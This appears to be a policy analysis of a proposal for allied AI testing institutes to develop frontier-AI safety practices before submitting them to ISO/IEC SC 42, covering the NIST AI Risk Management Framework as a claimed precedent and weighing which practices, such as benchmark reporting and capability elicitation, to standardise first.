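# Developing frontier AI safety practice among allied governments first, then taking it to ISO/IEC

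## The two-stage route and the bodies involved

The two-stage route is a proposal for making international safety standards for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In the allied stage, a small group of allied governments works out how to test these models and manage their risks. In the ISO/IEC stage, the group offers its results to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publish technical standards. Their joint subcommittee on AI, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42), is open to the standards body of any country. Supporters hope the small group can write a text quickly and that making it an international standard will then lead to wide use.

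Bodies for both stages already exist. Nine countries and the European Union have run a network of government testing institutes since November 2024, and the ISO/IEC subcommittee SC 42 has been issuing AI standards for longer than that. The link between them is weak, partly because of what a standard is and who can vote on one.

### Standards, guidance and company policies

ISO defines a standard as a document, settled by consensus and approved by a recognised body, that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. This is narrower than the everyday sense of any rule that people follow. *The International AI Standards Landscape*, a 2026 slide deck from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory, uses ISO's definition.

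Most of what governments publish about AI fails the approval condition. It is guidance, meaning advice that one agency or several together issue in their own name. The agencies may consult hundreds of outsiders, but they decide the wording and can change it the next year without asking anyone.

A company's safety policy reflects the agreement of even fewer people. An AI developer writes down which dangerous capabilities it will test its models for and what it will do if it finds them, and it can amend the document whenever it likes. Such policies may still be useful in drafting a standard. Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, urged the institutes to work towards consensus on safety practices, starting with company safety frameworks.

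Fort (2024) points out in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* that most standards are also voluntary, acquiring legal force only when policymakers refer to them in regulation. Fort adds that ISO and IEC earn money from their standards and keep most of them behind a paywall. Evaluators may therefore have to buy a document describing a practice that a government first published for free.

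### The institutes and the International Network

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI and studies its risks, whatever its current name. According to TIME's report on the institutes' first joint meeting, Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023 because they wanted the technical capacity to evaluate cutting-edge models themselves.

Both bodies have since changed names. The British one is now the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The American one, which sits inside NIST, began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* describes that change as a pivot away from "safety". The American body is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in line with President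 Trump's executive order renaming AI "super intelligence". *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) reports the order's effects on NASA.

Institutes bring testing experience to the route. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists CAISSI's duties, which include making voluntary agreements with developers, leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, and helping industry develop voluntary standards. A less neutral duty is to represent US interests abroad and work with NIST staff to ensure American dominance of international AI standards.

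Ten of these bodies form the International Network. They come from Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The network, then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 and described its members as technical organisations. It built on a statement of intent that governments had issued in Seoul that May.

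Signing the Seoul statement did not guarantee a place in the Network. Germany and Italy had both signed, but in September 2024 the US secretaries of commerce and state announced that Kenya would be the final member for the time being, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS. The Network is a typical allied venue in that its members are chosen or invited governments. China is not a member, but "allied" is still a loose description, since the group includes Kenya and not Germany.

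In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The UK Government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a refocusing on the science of measurement. In July 2026 the network published its first product under the new name, *Best Practice*, a guide to automated tests of large language models. It is written for third-party evaluators, organisations that assess AI models for governments and businesses. The guide covers how to choose, run and debug a test, but explicitly leaves out how to interpret the results. That is a sizeable omission for a route that is supposed to carry risk practice as well as evaluation practice, because a developer's hardest decisions come after the test results are in.

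### Why an institute has no vote of its own

ISO has 173 members. It admits one organisation per country, known as the national body, which is normally the one most representative of standardisation there. Companies and individuals cannot join. Only full members can vote; correspondent members observe, and subscriber members are kept informed. Each full member casts one vote for its country, whatever the size of the country's economy, according to *Help & FAQ* from ISO/TC 154, the ISO committee on business and administrative documents. IEC works similarly through national committees.

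Many national bodies are part of government or have a government mandate, while others are private. The US member is the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private organization that also provides SC 42's secretariat. CAISI and NIST therefore have no vote, even though they are part of the US government. NIST's slides list government agencies as one group of stakeholders among many in the US system. The British Standards Institution holds the UK seat, so UK AISI has no vote either.

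According to Fort, an institute can still advise its national body on AI questions and try to have one of its staff nominated to a working group, where experts draft the text. It can also write a document for its national body to put forward. NIST is now trying a version of this with its "zero drafts", which are full preliminary texts for standards bodies to start from. On paper, a willing national body might also give an institute a larger role, because ISO's membership manual lets a member delegate rights and obligations to another organisation while remaining responsible for them.

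The European Union is not a country, so it has no national body. ISO's page for SC 42 lists the European Commission among the liaison organisations, which contribute to the work without voting. Other liaisons include the OECD, the Partnership on AI and MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds benchmarks. The International Network is not listed, so it reaches SC 42 only through its members' separate national channels.

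Those channels have limited influence. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025), the subcommittee had 26 observers and 49 participating members, the national bodies that commit to taking part in the work and voting on drafts. More than a third of the national bodies came from developing countries. If all nine of the Network's countries voted together, they would cast at most nine of the 49 participating members' votes, under a fifth. Other European national bodies might join them, but each decides for itself. The electorate is also growing. Fort counted 39 participating members in August 2024, so SC 42 gained ten in little over a year.

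### The reasoning behind the sequence

Fort argues for starting small because a group of fairly like-minded countries could write texts quickly and revise them often, and because the institutes have the technical staff to get the content right. The weakness is legitimacy, since people outside a group of mostly rich democracies are less likely to accept its texts as fairly made. SC 42 has more legitimacy because of its broad membership and ISO's long record, but it works slowly and typically revises a standard only every five years. Fort therefore suggests, in a single sentence, that standards from the allied group could later go to SC 42 and become international ones. The suggestion rests on Fort's judgement of each venue's strengths, and Fort offers no timings or past cases to support it.

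Whether the sequence works depends on why countries accept a standard as legitimate. If a vote on the final text is enough, the sequence can work, and the allied governments lose little by going first. But if countries expect their own experts to help decide what the standard covers, they may feel that a finished document from ten governments leaves them only to approve it. Their delegates may then reopen it, and the months that the small group saved would be spent arguing over its choices again. Fort expects some resistance of this kind from countries outside the group, especially China, and from the established standards organisations. The stated aims of the United States will not reassure sceptics, since NIST's slides list countering "adversaries' growing influence" among the purposes of American leadership in standards.

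The claim that SC 42 lacks expertise is shakier. Fort argues that its members are general standards organisations, which have to collect knowledge from domestic stakeholders and may end up relaying the views of industry. SC 42 reports more than 800 individual experts across its groups, 40 published documents and 61 active projects, but it is unclear from the total how many of those experts have tested a frontier model. Experience of that kind is what the institutes would add.

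### Two tests: speed and uptake

Speed covers both the time until evaluators and developers have a text they can follow and the time until ISO/IEC approves an international version. The route could produce a usable text very quickly and still leave most of the world waiting years for the international one.

The answer also depends on the starting date. The Network's first guide took twenty months from the Network's launch, but about seven from the San Diego meeting, where members and industry representatives reached what NIST (2026) called a preliminary consensus on automated evaluation. The seven-month figure makes the Network look slightly faster than it was, because the guide builds on a document that NIST already had in draft.

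Uptake, meaning use of a standard, has four measures. The first is national adoption, in which a national body adopts an international standard as one of its country's own standards. The second is reference in law, in which a statute or regulator points to the standard. Trade rules give governments some reason to prefer international texts when they do this. The third is certification, in which an outside auditor checks an organisation against the standard. The fourth is use by frontier developers, the few companies whose models the standards are mainly meant to cover.

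Fifty countries might adopt a testing standard that no leading laboratory follows, or every leading laboratory might follow one that no law mentions. To count as universal, uptake also has to extend beyond the Network's countries. CAISI has already assessed GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, so American officials regard developers outside the alliance as worth testing. It is harder to tell whether those developers would test themselves by the same rules.

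### How one practice would pass through both stages

For example, an evaluator might give a model 200 questions from a public test set and report a score of 71%. With one attempt per question, chance alone gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 65% to 77%, so a rival model that scores 75% may be no better. The score also depends on how many attempts the evaluator allows. If the model gets a particular question right half the time, and the evaluator allows five tries and counts any success as a pass, the model will pass that question 97% of the time.

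In the allied stage, institutes that have met these problems agree on what an evaluator should record and report. Under the Network's guide, evaluators report the uncertainty around a score and the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model works on a question before answering. They record the model version and the provider, because the same model can have materially different capabilities when served by different providers. They note whether safeguards were on and keep full logs. They adjust their prompts on one part of the questions and take the final score from a separate part, typically 20 to 30% of the total.

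Keeping the held-out questions separate stops evaluators from tuning their way to a flattering score, but it makes the result less precise. With 50 held-out questions, the interval around 71% widens to about 58% to 84%. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says that the absolute number of questions usually matters more.

The ISO/IEC stage of the example is hypothetical. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), which announced the guide, calls for continued coordination with standards bodies but does not mention a submission to SC 42. To make one, an institute would take the reporting rules to its national body, which would propose them as a new project or feed them into an existing one. The 42119 series on testing AI, to which NIST already contributes, would be an obvious place for them.

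Experts from other countries would then review the text. A delegate from a country with few evaluators might ask which records a small laboratory can skip, which the Network's guide does not specify. Another might want separate scores for separate languages. The Network's members agreed in early 2026 that evaluations should take account of languages and cultures, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, but the July guide has no step for this. If the drafters wanted certification to follow, they would also have to turn recommendations into requirements, because the guide sets out what evaluators "should" do and an auditor needs to know what they must do.

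National bodies would vote on successive drafts. If they approved the final draft, an evaluator in Brazil or Rwanda could work from the same list of things to report as an evaluator in London, provided someone there had bought the standard and had a reason to use it.

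## Whether the NIST AI Risk Management Framework is a precedent

Supporters of the two-stage route often offer a past example, which Fort's argument lacks. They say that concepts from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide released in January 2023, reached two international standards published later that year, ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42001. If they are right, something like the two-stage route has already worked once.

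There is little evidence for this. Both standards grew mainly out of earlier ISO work, which NIST also drew on. There appears to be no public record of NIST submitting any of its text to either project, though ISO/IEC 42001 does contain a reference to the framework.

NIST's framework divides AI risk management into four functions: Govern (building a culture of risk management), Map (understanding the context and identifying risks), Measure (assessing and tracking them) and Manage (deciding which to act on and acting). Together, the functions contain 72 numbered outcomes. ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on managing AI risk. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, objectives and processes through which an organisation runs its AI work. Organisations can seek certification to it. ISO (2023) describes it as a way of managing AI across a whole organisation,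 without looking at the details of specific applications.

### Dates

Work on 23894 began two years before work on the framework. Longterm Wiki's *ISO/IEC 23894:2023*, which reproduces ISO's own page for the standard, dates the project's approval to 6 June 2019 and its committee draft, an early text for national bodies to comment on, to 1 June 2020. Congress asked NIST for a framework after that, in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2021, according to *NIST Seeks Feedback on Draft AI Risk Management Framework*, a note from the law firm Wiley. NIST asked the public for ideas on 29 July 2021, nearly fourteen months after the committee draft of 23894, and Wiley's note dates NIST's first draft to 17 March 2022.

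NIST then worked faster than SC 42. NIST's *AI RMF Development* (2021) lists a concept paper, two drafts and three workshops before version 1.0 on 26 January 2023, eighteen months after the request for ideas. The second draft, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), is dated 18 August. On the day it released version 1.0, NIST published a comparison with 23894, NIST's *Crosswalk AI RMF (1.0) and ISO/IEC FDIS 23894* (2023). The ISO text was already at final draft and came out eleven days later, on 6 February, according to the catalogue of the Serbian standards institute, ISS's *ISO/IEC 23894:2023* (2023). Version 1.0 therefore came too late to shape 23894. NIST's concept paper and drafts overlapped with the later part of the ISO work, though, so the dates alone can't rule out some influence from them.

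The NIST framework had more room to influence 42001. British comments on the draft international standard, the version that goes out for public comment, closed on 2 January 2023, according to AI Standards Hub. iTeh Standards' *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023) gives 22 September for the final draft. The cover of that draft, from ISO/IEC (2023), sets the vote for 6 October to 1 December, and Genorma's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2023) dates publication to 18 December. SC 42 had a full draft before NIST released version 1.0, but it then had almost eight months to read version 1.0 before finishing the final draft.

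| Date | NIST framework | ISO/IEC 23894 | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 June 2019 | | Project approved | |
| 1 June 2020 | | Committee draft registered | |
| 29 July 2021 | Request for information | | |
| 13 December 2021 | Concept paper | | |
| 17 March 2022 | First draft | | |
| 18 August 2022 | Second draft | | |
| 2 January 2023 | | | UK comments close on draft international standard |
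| 26 January 2023 | Version 1.0 | Already at final draft | |
| 6 February 2023 | | Published | |
| 22 September 2023 | | | Final draft released |
| 6 October to 1 December 2023 | | | Vote on final draft |
| 18 December 2023 | | | Published |

### Structure and definitions

SC 42 probably didn't model 23894 on the framework, since the two documents divide the subject differently. According to the revised crosswalk on NIST's website, 23894 follows the structure of ISO 31000, ISO's general guide to risk management, and adds advice on AI where needed. In its own 2023 comparison, NIST marked eight clauses of 23894 as references to the 2018 edition of ISO 31000, including those on roles, resources and monitoring. The clauses of 23894 don't match the NIST functions one to one. The clause on recording and reporting, for instance, falls under Map, Measure and Manage.

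The catalogue entry for the Australian edition, Standards Australia's *AS ISO/IEC 23894:2023* (2023), lists three cited references: ISO's risk management guidelines, its risk vocabulary and the ISO/IEC standard on AI terminology. A catalogue might leave out works that are not standards, so NIST's absence from the list is only weak evidence that the standard does not cite its work.

The structure of 42001 also comes from ISO. Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001 : 2023* (2024), India's identical edition, contains the full text. Its main clauses run from the organisation's context through leadership, planning, support and operation to performance evaluation and improvement. SC 42 took this order, the clause titles and the core definitions from a template that ISO uses for all its management system standards, including those on quality and information security. Four further definitions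 are credited to other ISO or ISO/IEC documents.

The AI-specific parts of ISO/IEC 42001 are mostly the requirement to assess an AI system's impact and two annexes, which list 38 controls and explain how to apply them. NIST's ideas could have entered the standard more easily through these parts than through the main clauses. But another annex, which lists seven sources of risk, from complex environments to immature technology, has a clear source within SC 42. Its headings match those in an annex to ISO/IEC 23894, another SC 42 standard, in the same order.

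It is easier to show that the NIST framework borrowed from international standards than that they borrowed from it. NIST says version 1.0 takes account of international standards and cites them. The framework uses ISO 31000's definition of risk management and adapts that standard's definition of risk. Its definition of an AI system draws on the OECD's and on ISO/IEC 22989, the AI terminology standard that ISO/IEC 42001 also relies on.

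ISO/IEC 42001 can appear to borrow from the NIST framework where the two share a source. Both describe a safe system in almost the same words, as one that does not endanger life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions. NIST credits that wording to ISO/IEC TS 5723, a 2022 vocabulary of trustworthiness.

### Stated origins and the search for a submission

The most direct statement about origins is in a crosswalk on NIST's website, and it concerns two other SC 42 standards, ISO/IEC 5338 on the AI life cycle and ISO/IEC 5339 on AI applications. The crosswalk reports that the framework and these two standards "were developed independently", with some shared foundations in ISO/IEC 22989. INCITS, the American standards organisation whose AI committee prepares US positions for SC 42, supplied the crosswalk in April 2024, and its members were well placed to know of any American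 contribution.

The same crosswalk compares trustworthiness terms. Of the seven characteristics in NIST's framework, "safe" and "privacy-enhanced" have no counterpart in the relevant part of 5339, which adds controllability, predictability and dependability. According to INCITS, most of 5339's terms come from earlier ISO/IEC texts. This doesn't establish the origins of 23894 or 42001, but it does show that SC 42 relied on its own vocabulary in a standard published a year after the framework.

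The only explicit link between ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST is a note to clause 4.1, where the drafters mention that the framework also describes the roles people play in an AI system's life cycle. Notes in ISO standards impose no requirements. The matching bibliography entry, the last of 29, shows that someone viewed NIST's web page on 17 April 2023, after British comments on the draft had closed. Of the other 28 entries, 27 are ISO or IEC documents. The drafters also got NIST's name wrong, calling it the "National Institute of Technology". So somebody on the committee knew the framework and thought it useful to readers, but the drafters didn't attribute any of the standard's content to NIST in the note.

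NIST's own account also suggests that SC 42 had not incorporated the framework's text. In spring 2024, after both standards were out, NIST still had a page that listed incorporating the framework into international standards as something to encourage. NIST argued that this would make the framework more valuable, and it also made it a priority to keep aligning the framework with international standards. If SC 42 had already incorporated the text, that page would have been an obvious place to announce it.

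American experts could still have brought NIST's ideas to SC 42, since NIST takes part in international standards work and ANSI runs the committee's secretariat. A secretariat administers a committee, however, and does not decide what its standards contain. There appears to be no public record of a US expert proposing wording from the framework for either standard. This does not rule out their influence, because SC 42 does not normally publish national bodies' comments on its drafts, and an expert can argue for an idea without naming its source.

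### One function beside its clauses in 42001

Another argument for influence rests on how closely the texts match. Microsoft supplied a crosswalk, available on NIST's website, that pairs each of the framework's 72 outcomes with at least one clause in the final draft of 42001. But paired texts can still differ, as three of the 22 outcomes in the Measure function show. That function is the closest to the evaluation work of AI safety institutes.

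| Outcome in the framework | Clauses that Microsoft paired with it | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Measure 1.1: choose ways to measure the most significant risks first, and document any that cannot be measured | 6.1.1 and 6.1.2, on planning and risk assessment | The organisation must assess consequences and likelihood consistently, but these clauses give no instruction for risks it cannot measure |
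| Measure 1.3: involve independent assessors, or internal experts who were not front-line developers, in regular assessments | 9.2.2, on internal audits, and four clauses on risk and impact assessment | Auditors must be impartial, but they audit the management system and not the AI system |
| Measure 2.6: demonstrate that a system is safe, within the organisation's risk tolerance and able to fail safely | 8.2 and three clauses of guidance on validation, monitoring and event logs | The organisation sets its own criteria for validation, and none of these clauses asks that the system fail safely |

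The difference over independent assessment would matter for a frontier model. A developer could pass a thorough internal audit under 9.2.2 even if no one outside the development team had tested the model. Meeting Measure 1.3 would require a different kind of check, by people who know how to probe the system.

ISO/IEC 42001 is stricter than NIST's framework in other respects. An organisation must justify in writing its decision to leave out any of the listed controls, and designated managers must approve the risk that remains after treatment. NIST's outcomes are voluntary, so a company can adopt as many of them as it likes.

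Even a close match between the framework and an ISO/IEC standard would be weak evidence that either influenced the other, because any two serious texts on AI risk will cover roles, testing, monitoring and incidents. Matching clauses also depends on judgement. NIST's 2023 comparison with ISO/IEC 23894 left out the standard's clause on risk evaluation, but the INCITS committee that revised the comparison in August 2025 placed that clause under the framework's Measure function. The committee also found that the standard's clause on communicating with and consulting interested parties during the risk process matches nothing in the framework.

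### What a crosswalk achieves that submission does not

A crosswalk is useful because it requires no agreement from SC 42. NIST was able to publish its comparison with 23894 on the day it released the framework, without a project proposal or a ballot. A company already using the framework can use Microsoft's table to see which parts of 42001 its existing work may cover and where to look for gaps. A crosswalk changes neither text, so NIST doesn't have to let other countries rewrite its framework to make it compatible.

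Allied governments have also used the method with their own documents. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* lists an October 2023 crosswalk between the framework and AI Verify, Singapore's AI testing framework. Japan's AI safety institute supplied comparisons of terminology and concepts in 2024, and South Korea added a crosswalk for its guidebook on trustworthy AI that December. Each country could connect its guidance to NIST's without first agreeing on a common text.

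NIST's staff check that a submitted crosswalk reflects the framework accurately, but a listing does not imply endorsement or mean that either document fully covers the other. NIST's rules also call for the matched resource to be free to use, yet the list includes ISO standards that cost 155 and 225 Swiss francs. Crosswalks can also go out of date, and NIST now marks its first one with ISO/IEC 23894 as superseded.

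A successful submission changes the international text. When India adopted ISO/IEC 42001 without changes in July 2024, it adopted every requirement that SC 42 had agreed. The only NIST material in that text was the note in clause 4.1 and the misspelled reference. A crosswalk could help an Indian company compare the standard with the NIST framework, but it could not add an outcome like Measure 2.6 to the Indian standard.

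### How far the precedent holds

ISO/IEC 23894 gives the two-stage route almost no support, because SC 42 had a committee draft before NIST began its framework, and the published standard follows ISO 31000. The only documented influence on ISO/IEC 42001 is a reference to the framework, added late in drafting. People who worked on both texts may also have brought some of NIST's thinking into the controls in 42001, but no documents show this.

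The framework is also an imperfect test of the route because no allied venue produced it. Congress directed NIST to write it, and NIST took public comments. If its text were shown to have entered ISO/IEC 42001, that would show that one country's guidance can become international, but not whether SC 42 would accept a text that a closed group of governments had agreed among themselves. NIST's older Cybersecurity Framework has the same limitation.

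The NIST framework does offer a precedent for keeping separate texts compatible. NIST built on ISO's definitions from the start and published its comparisons of the texts early, so organisations could use them together without waiting for a vote. The International Network could do the same by writing its guides in ISO/IEC vocabulary where that exists. This would probably help less with frontier testing, because NIST could draw on decades of ISO work on general risk management, while ISO has much less on how to test a model for dangerous capabilities.

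SC 42's files could change this assessment. The comments on 42001 from 2022 and 2023 would show whether the US national body or anyone else proposed wording from the framework, and whether the editors accepted it.

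## Deciding which practices to develop among allies first

ISO already covers general risk management, so allied governments would add little by writing another guide to it. They can contribute more on newer subjects, such as testing a model for dangerous capabilities. But those subjects are also the least settled, and a group that picks one too early may spend a year on a text that the next generation of models makes obsolete.

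### Fort's three groupings

In *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, Fort compares three groups that could write frontier safety standards. The Seoul group is the ten countries and the European Union that signed the Seoul Declaration in May 2024. Its membership is nearly the same as the International Network's. The US–China group could also include the other Seoul signatories. The global group is the full membership of SC 42.

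Fort rates each group on responsiveness (how quickly it can write and revise standards), legitimacy (how many of the affected people and countries take part and endorse the result) and expertise (whether it has the technical knowledge to write usable standards). Fort also assigns each group the types of standard that suit it.

| Group | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Suitable standards | Fort's example |
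|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration signatories | High | Low | High | Process and management, testing and measurement | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| United States and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Process and management | Incident response and recovery plans |
| SC 42's full membership | Low | High | Low | Terminology, and interfaces that let systems work together | Shared methods for interpretability, the study of why a model behaves as it does |

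Fort suggests the two-stage route only for the Seoul group, whose standards "could be later submitted" to SC 42, and not for a US–China text. Fort mainly proposes running several tracks at once, each producing the standards it is suited to, with the institutes taking part in all of them to keep the results consistent.

### Which ratings rest on evidence

SC 42's low rating for responsiveness has the best support. Fort cites the usual five-year revision cycle, though the committee can start a revision at any time. ISO/IEC 23894 also supports the rating, since SC 42 took three years and eight months to get it from an approved project to a published standard.

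The Seoul group's high rating was a forecast, because when Fort wrote in August 2024, only five of the signatories had an institute and the Network had not yet launched. The Network's quick work on its testing guide gives the forecast some support. But no national body had to vote on that guide, so its speed is weak evidence of how fast the group could write something that would pass an ISO ballot.

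The expertise ratings measure knowledge of AI. The order might well reverse if they measured knowledge of standards, because Fort expects most institutes would need a wider mandate, more staff and more experience of standards work before they could take on the role.

Fort relies most on judgement when rating legitimacy. The summary table rates the Seoul group "Low", but the discussion says only that the group's exclusivity "might slightly decrease" its legitimacy. Fort also hopes for an "AISI effect", in which other countries copy the institutes' standards much as they have copied EU rules. The paper has no survey or past case to show which effect is likelier. Fort can support SC 42's high rating with its membership, which includes Brazil, India and Saudi Arabia, and with ISO's catalogue of more than 24,500 standards. This evidence shows that many countries take part, but not that frontier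 developers would trust the committee's standards.

### Maturity, overlap and publication

Fort's criteria help decide who should write a standard, but not whether anyone can write a good one yet, whether somebody is already writing one, or whether the result could be made public.

NIST's *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024) is the most useful guide to the science. It sorts topics by how clearly people need a standard, how much global involvement would improve it, how useful it would be to have one soon, and how solid the underlying research is. NIST applied these criteria qualitatively and called for more rigorous ways to judge readiness. Dunietz, Latonero and Roberts (2025) reissued the plan under the same title with minor editorial updates, so its list of topics still reflects the science of mid-2024.

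| NIST's tier | Topics |
|---|---|
| Urgently needed and ready | Terminology, testing methods and metrics, origins of digital content, risk management, security and privacy, transparency about systems and data, training data, incident response |
| Needs more research first | Energy use of models, conformity assessment (checking whether an organisation meets a standard), test datasets |
| Needs foundational work | Interpretability and explainability, how people and AI systems work together, hardware performance |

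A topic can be in the top tier when only one part of it is ready. For testing, NIST considers general methods mature, such as showing that a test measures what it is meant to measure. Red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), tests of how well safeguards work, and the choice of methods for safety risks are not yet ready, in its view. These are the parts that matter most for frontier models. NIST warns that a standard written before the science is mature may be counterproductive or even technically incoherent.

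By this measure, two of Fort's three examples look premature. Interpretability is in NIST's least-ready tier. Safety thresholds depend on how much risk an organisation will accept, and NIST wants more foundational work on that too. The third example, incident response, is on the ready list.

Overlap with existing work matters because SC 42 already has projects on testing and published standards on risk. If a project covers the practice, an institute can probably do more by sending comments to its national body than by starting a separate text. Some overlap helps, though, because when an allied text extends an existing project, it is clear where to submit it.

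Allies can't submit anything to ISO/IEC that they would want to keep from a rival government or a criminal, because delegates from every participating country can read the drafts and anyone can buy the finished standard. This rules out submitting prompts that get a model to explain how to make a weapon, but the allies can often still publish the procedure for finding such prompts.

### Where company frameworks and standards differ

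Company safety frameworks offer another way to find gaps. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international risk standards, step by step from assigning responsibility to choosing safeguards, and notes what each side lacks. Its main reference points are ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC Guide 51, which explains how to address safety when writing any standard.

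The companies were ahead of the standards on several practical points. Anthropic and Microsoft start with a preliminary check and do a deeper assessment if the results call for one. Google tests models with scaffolding, the tools and software a user might build around the model, so the test reflects what a finished product could do. Some companies have procedures for reporting serious incidents, which Ziosi and colleagues did not find explicitly addressed in any of the three reference standards. OpenAI's framework mentions testing by outsiders, which they found risk standards rarely cover.

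The standards were stronger than the companies on the reasoning behind a decision. Under ISO's approach, an organisation defines what it means by risk, decides how it will measure likelihood and consequences, and records how uncertain its information is. The companies mostly describe a dangerous capability and attach safeguards to it, without stating how likely or severe the harm would be. When they use several kinds of test, they often don't explain how they combine the results into one judgement.

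Ziosi and colleagues worked from public documents, so the companies may do more internally than the comparison shows. The comparison still suggests that allied governments should look first at practices that some developers already follow and ISO has yet to describe. Institutes can test such practices on real models, but they would do better to borrow from ISO on the reasoning behind risk decisions.

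### Sorting five practices

The table applies these tests to five practices. The last column is a judgement, and some of the entries could change within a year.

| Practice | State of the science | Existing ISO/IEC work | Can the text be public? | Where to start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark reporting | Good enough for general rules | Testing projects under way | Yes | Allies, then SC 42 soon |
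| Capability elicitation | Developing | Little in the risk standards | The method can, some prompts can't | Allies, for longer |
| Agent evaluation | Early | Hard to judge, and not a topic in NIST's plan | Mostly | Allies, as joint experiments before any standard |
| Incident response | Good in related fields | A gap in the risk standards | Plans can, incident details often can't | SC 42, with a separate channel between governments |
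| Risk thresholds | Weak on where to set them | General rules on risk criteria | Yes | Allies, on how to justify a threshold but not on its level |

Benchmark reporting is the easiest choice. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) notes that changing the prompts can significantly alter a system's benchmark results, so two scores are hard to compare unless both evaluators disclose their prompts. A list of things to disclose reveals nothing dangerous, and the Network has already written most of one. Its members could try the list out for a few months, but a long allied stage would mainly delay the countries that had no say in the list.

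**Capability elicitation** means trying to get a model to show the most it can do, using better prompts, more attempts or extra tools. An evaluator who tries too little may mistake a dangerous model for a safe one. There is no agreed measure of how much effort is enough, and UK AISI has said that evaluations can't yet certify a system as safe, according to Scholefield and colleagues.

This practice has the strongest case for being developed among allies first. The institutes have direct experience of it, and they can share sensitive prompts in confidence while agreeing on a public procedure. The risk standards that Ziosi and colleagues examined don't cover techniques like Google's scaffolding. The institutes would first need to run the same procedure on the same model and check whether they get similar results. Until then, they could ask evaluators to report how much effort they put in, without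 setting a minimum.

**Agent evaluation** tests systems that carry out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Small changes in the test set-up can greatly change the results. Suppose a task has 20 steps and an agent gets each one right 97% of the time. If the errors are independent and it can't recover from any of them, it will finish the task about 54% of the time. If better tools raise the rate per step to 99%, it will finish about 82% of the time. Two laboratories that give the same model different tools could therefore get very different results.

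NIST's plan has no separate topic for agents, and its closest entry, testing in realistic settings, is among those that need more work. Allied institutes could run shared experiments and publish the results, including the failures. They would be unwise to send a draft to SC 42 until they know which parts of the set-up must match for results to agree.

Incident response looks different because its value depends on who takes part. If a model causes harm across borders, a plan that only ten governments use may leave out the country where the problem started. NIST lists the topic as ready for standardisation, though it thinks the question of how to respond to different kinds of incident may need more study. Drafters can borrow from cybersecurity, healthcare and the OECD's work on defining an AI incident, none of which depends on secret knowledge held by a few institutes. SC 42 could begin with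 how an organisation prepares for incidents and whom it tells, while governments separately arrange to warn each other.

**Risk thresholds** mark the level of risk or capability at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. Fort assigns them to the Seoul group because its members have similar values and risk tolerance. That would probably make agreement within the group easier, but countries with other values would have little reason to accept a text based on those shared values when it reaches ISO/IEC.

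The science behind risk thresholds is weak too. Aviation limits catastrophic failures to fewer than one per billion flight hours, but AI companies have nothing comparable. Ziosi and colleagues found mostly qualitative thresholds that differ between companies, with no clear sign that one company's levels correspond to another's. Some researchers use the computation spent on training as a rough signal of risk, but disagree about the amount. Proposals for international agreements that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed would start oversight at anywhere from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a ten-thousandfold range.

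According to Scholefield and colleagues, Righetti argues that a model that fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model might answer biology questions well but be unable to help a beginner make a weapon. Allied governments could usefully agree on how developers should explain their thresholds, including what harm they have in mind and how likely it is. Each government could then decide how much risk to accept.

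### Starting in SC 42

Fort considers skipping the allied stage the easiest of the three options to arrange, because the committee already exists and has a long list of AI projects. The institutes would work through their national bodies. Delegates from India or Brazil would help decide from the start what a standard covers, so they would have less reason to reopen it later.

NIST's plan recommends international standards over national or regional ones where they are an option, and calls for the work to be done in open forums. It also cites the World Trade Organization's definition of an international standard, which requires the adopting body to be open to all WTO members. A Network text can't meet that definition, even if many evaluators use it.

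However, NIST concedes that international standards typically move much more slowly than national frameworks. SC 42 can take up a project only after a national body proposes it and other members approve it, so a practice that only a few institutes understand could wait a long time for a sponsor. NIST advises identifying shared ideas through global collaboration and getting them into standardisation faster, which is close to the two-stage route with a short first stage. It also advises anyone writing early guidelines to seek as wide a range of views as is feasible. An allied group could do this by inviting outside comments while its members keep control of the drafting.

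Starting in SC 42 is a serious option for benchmark reporting and incident response. It is a much weaker option for capability elicitation, because the institutes would have to develop the method in front of people from whom they need to withhold some details.

### Agreeing a text with China first

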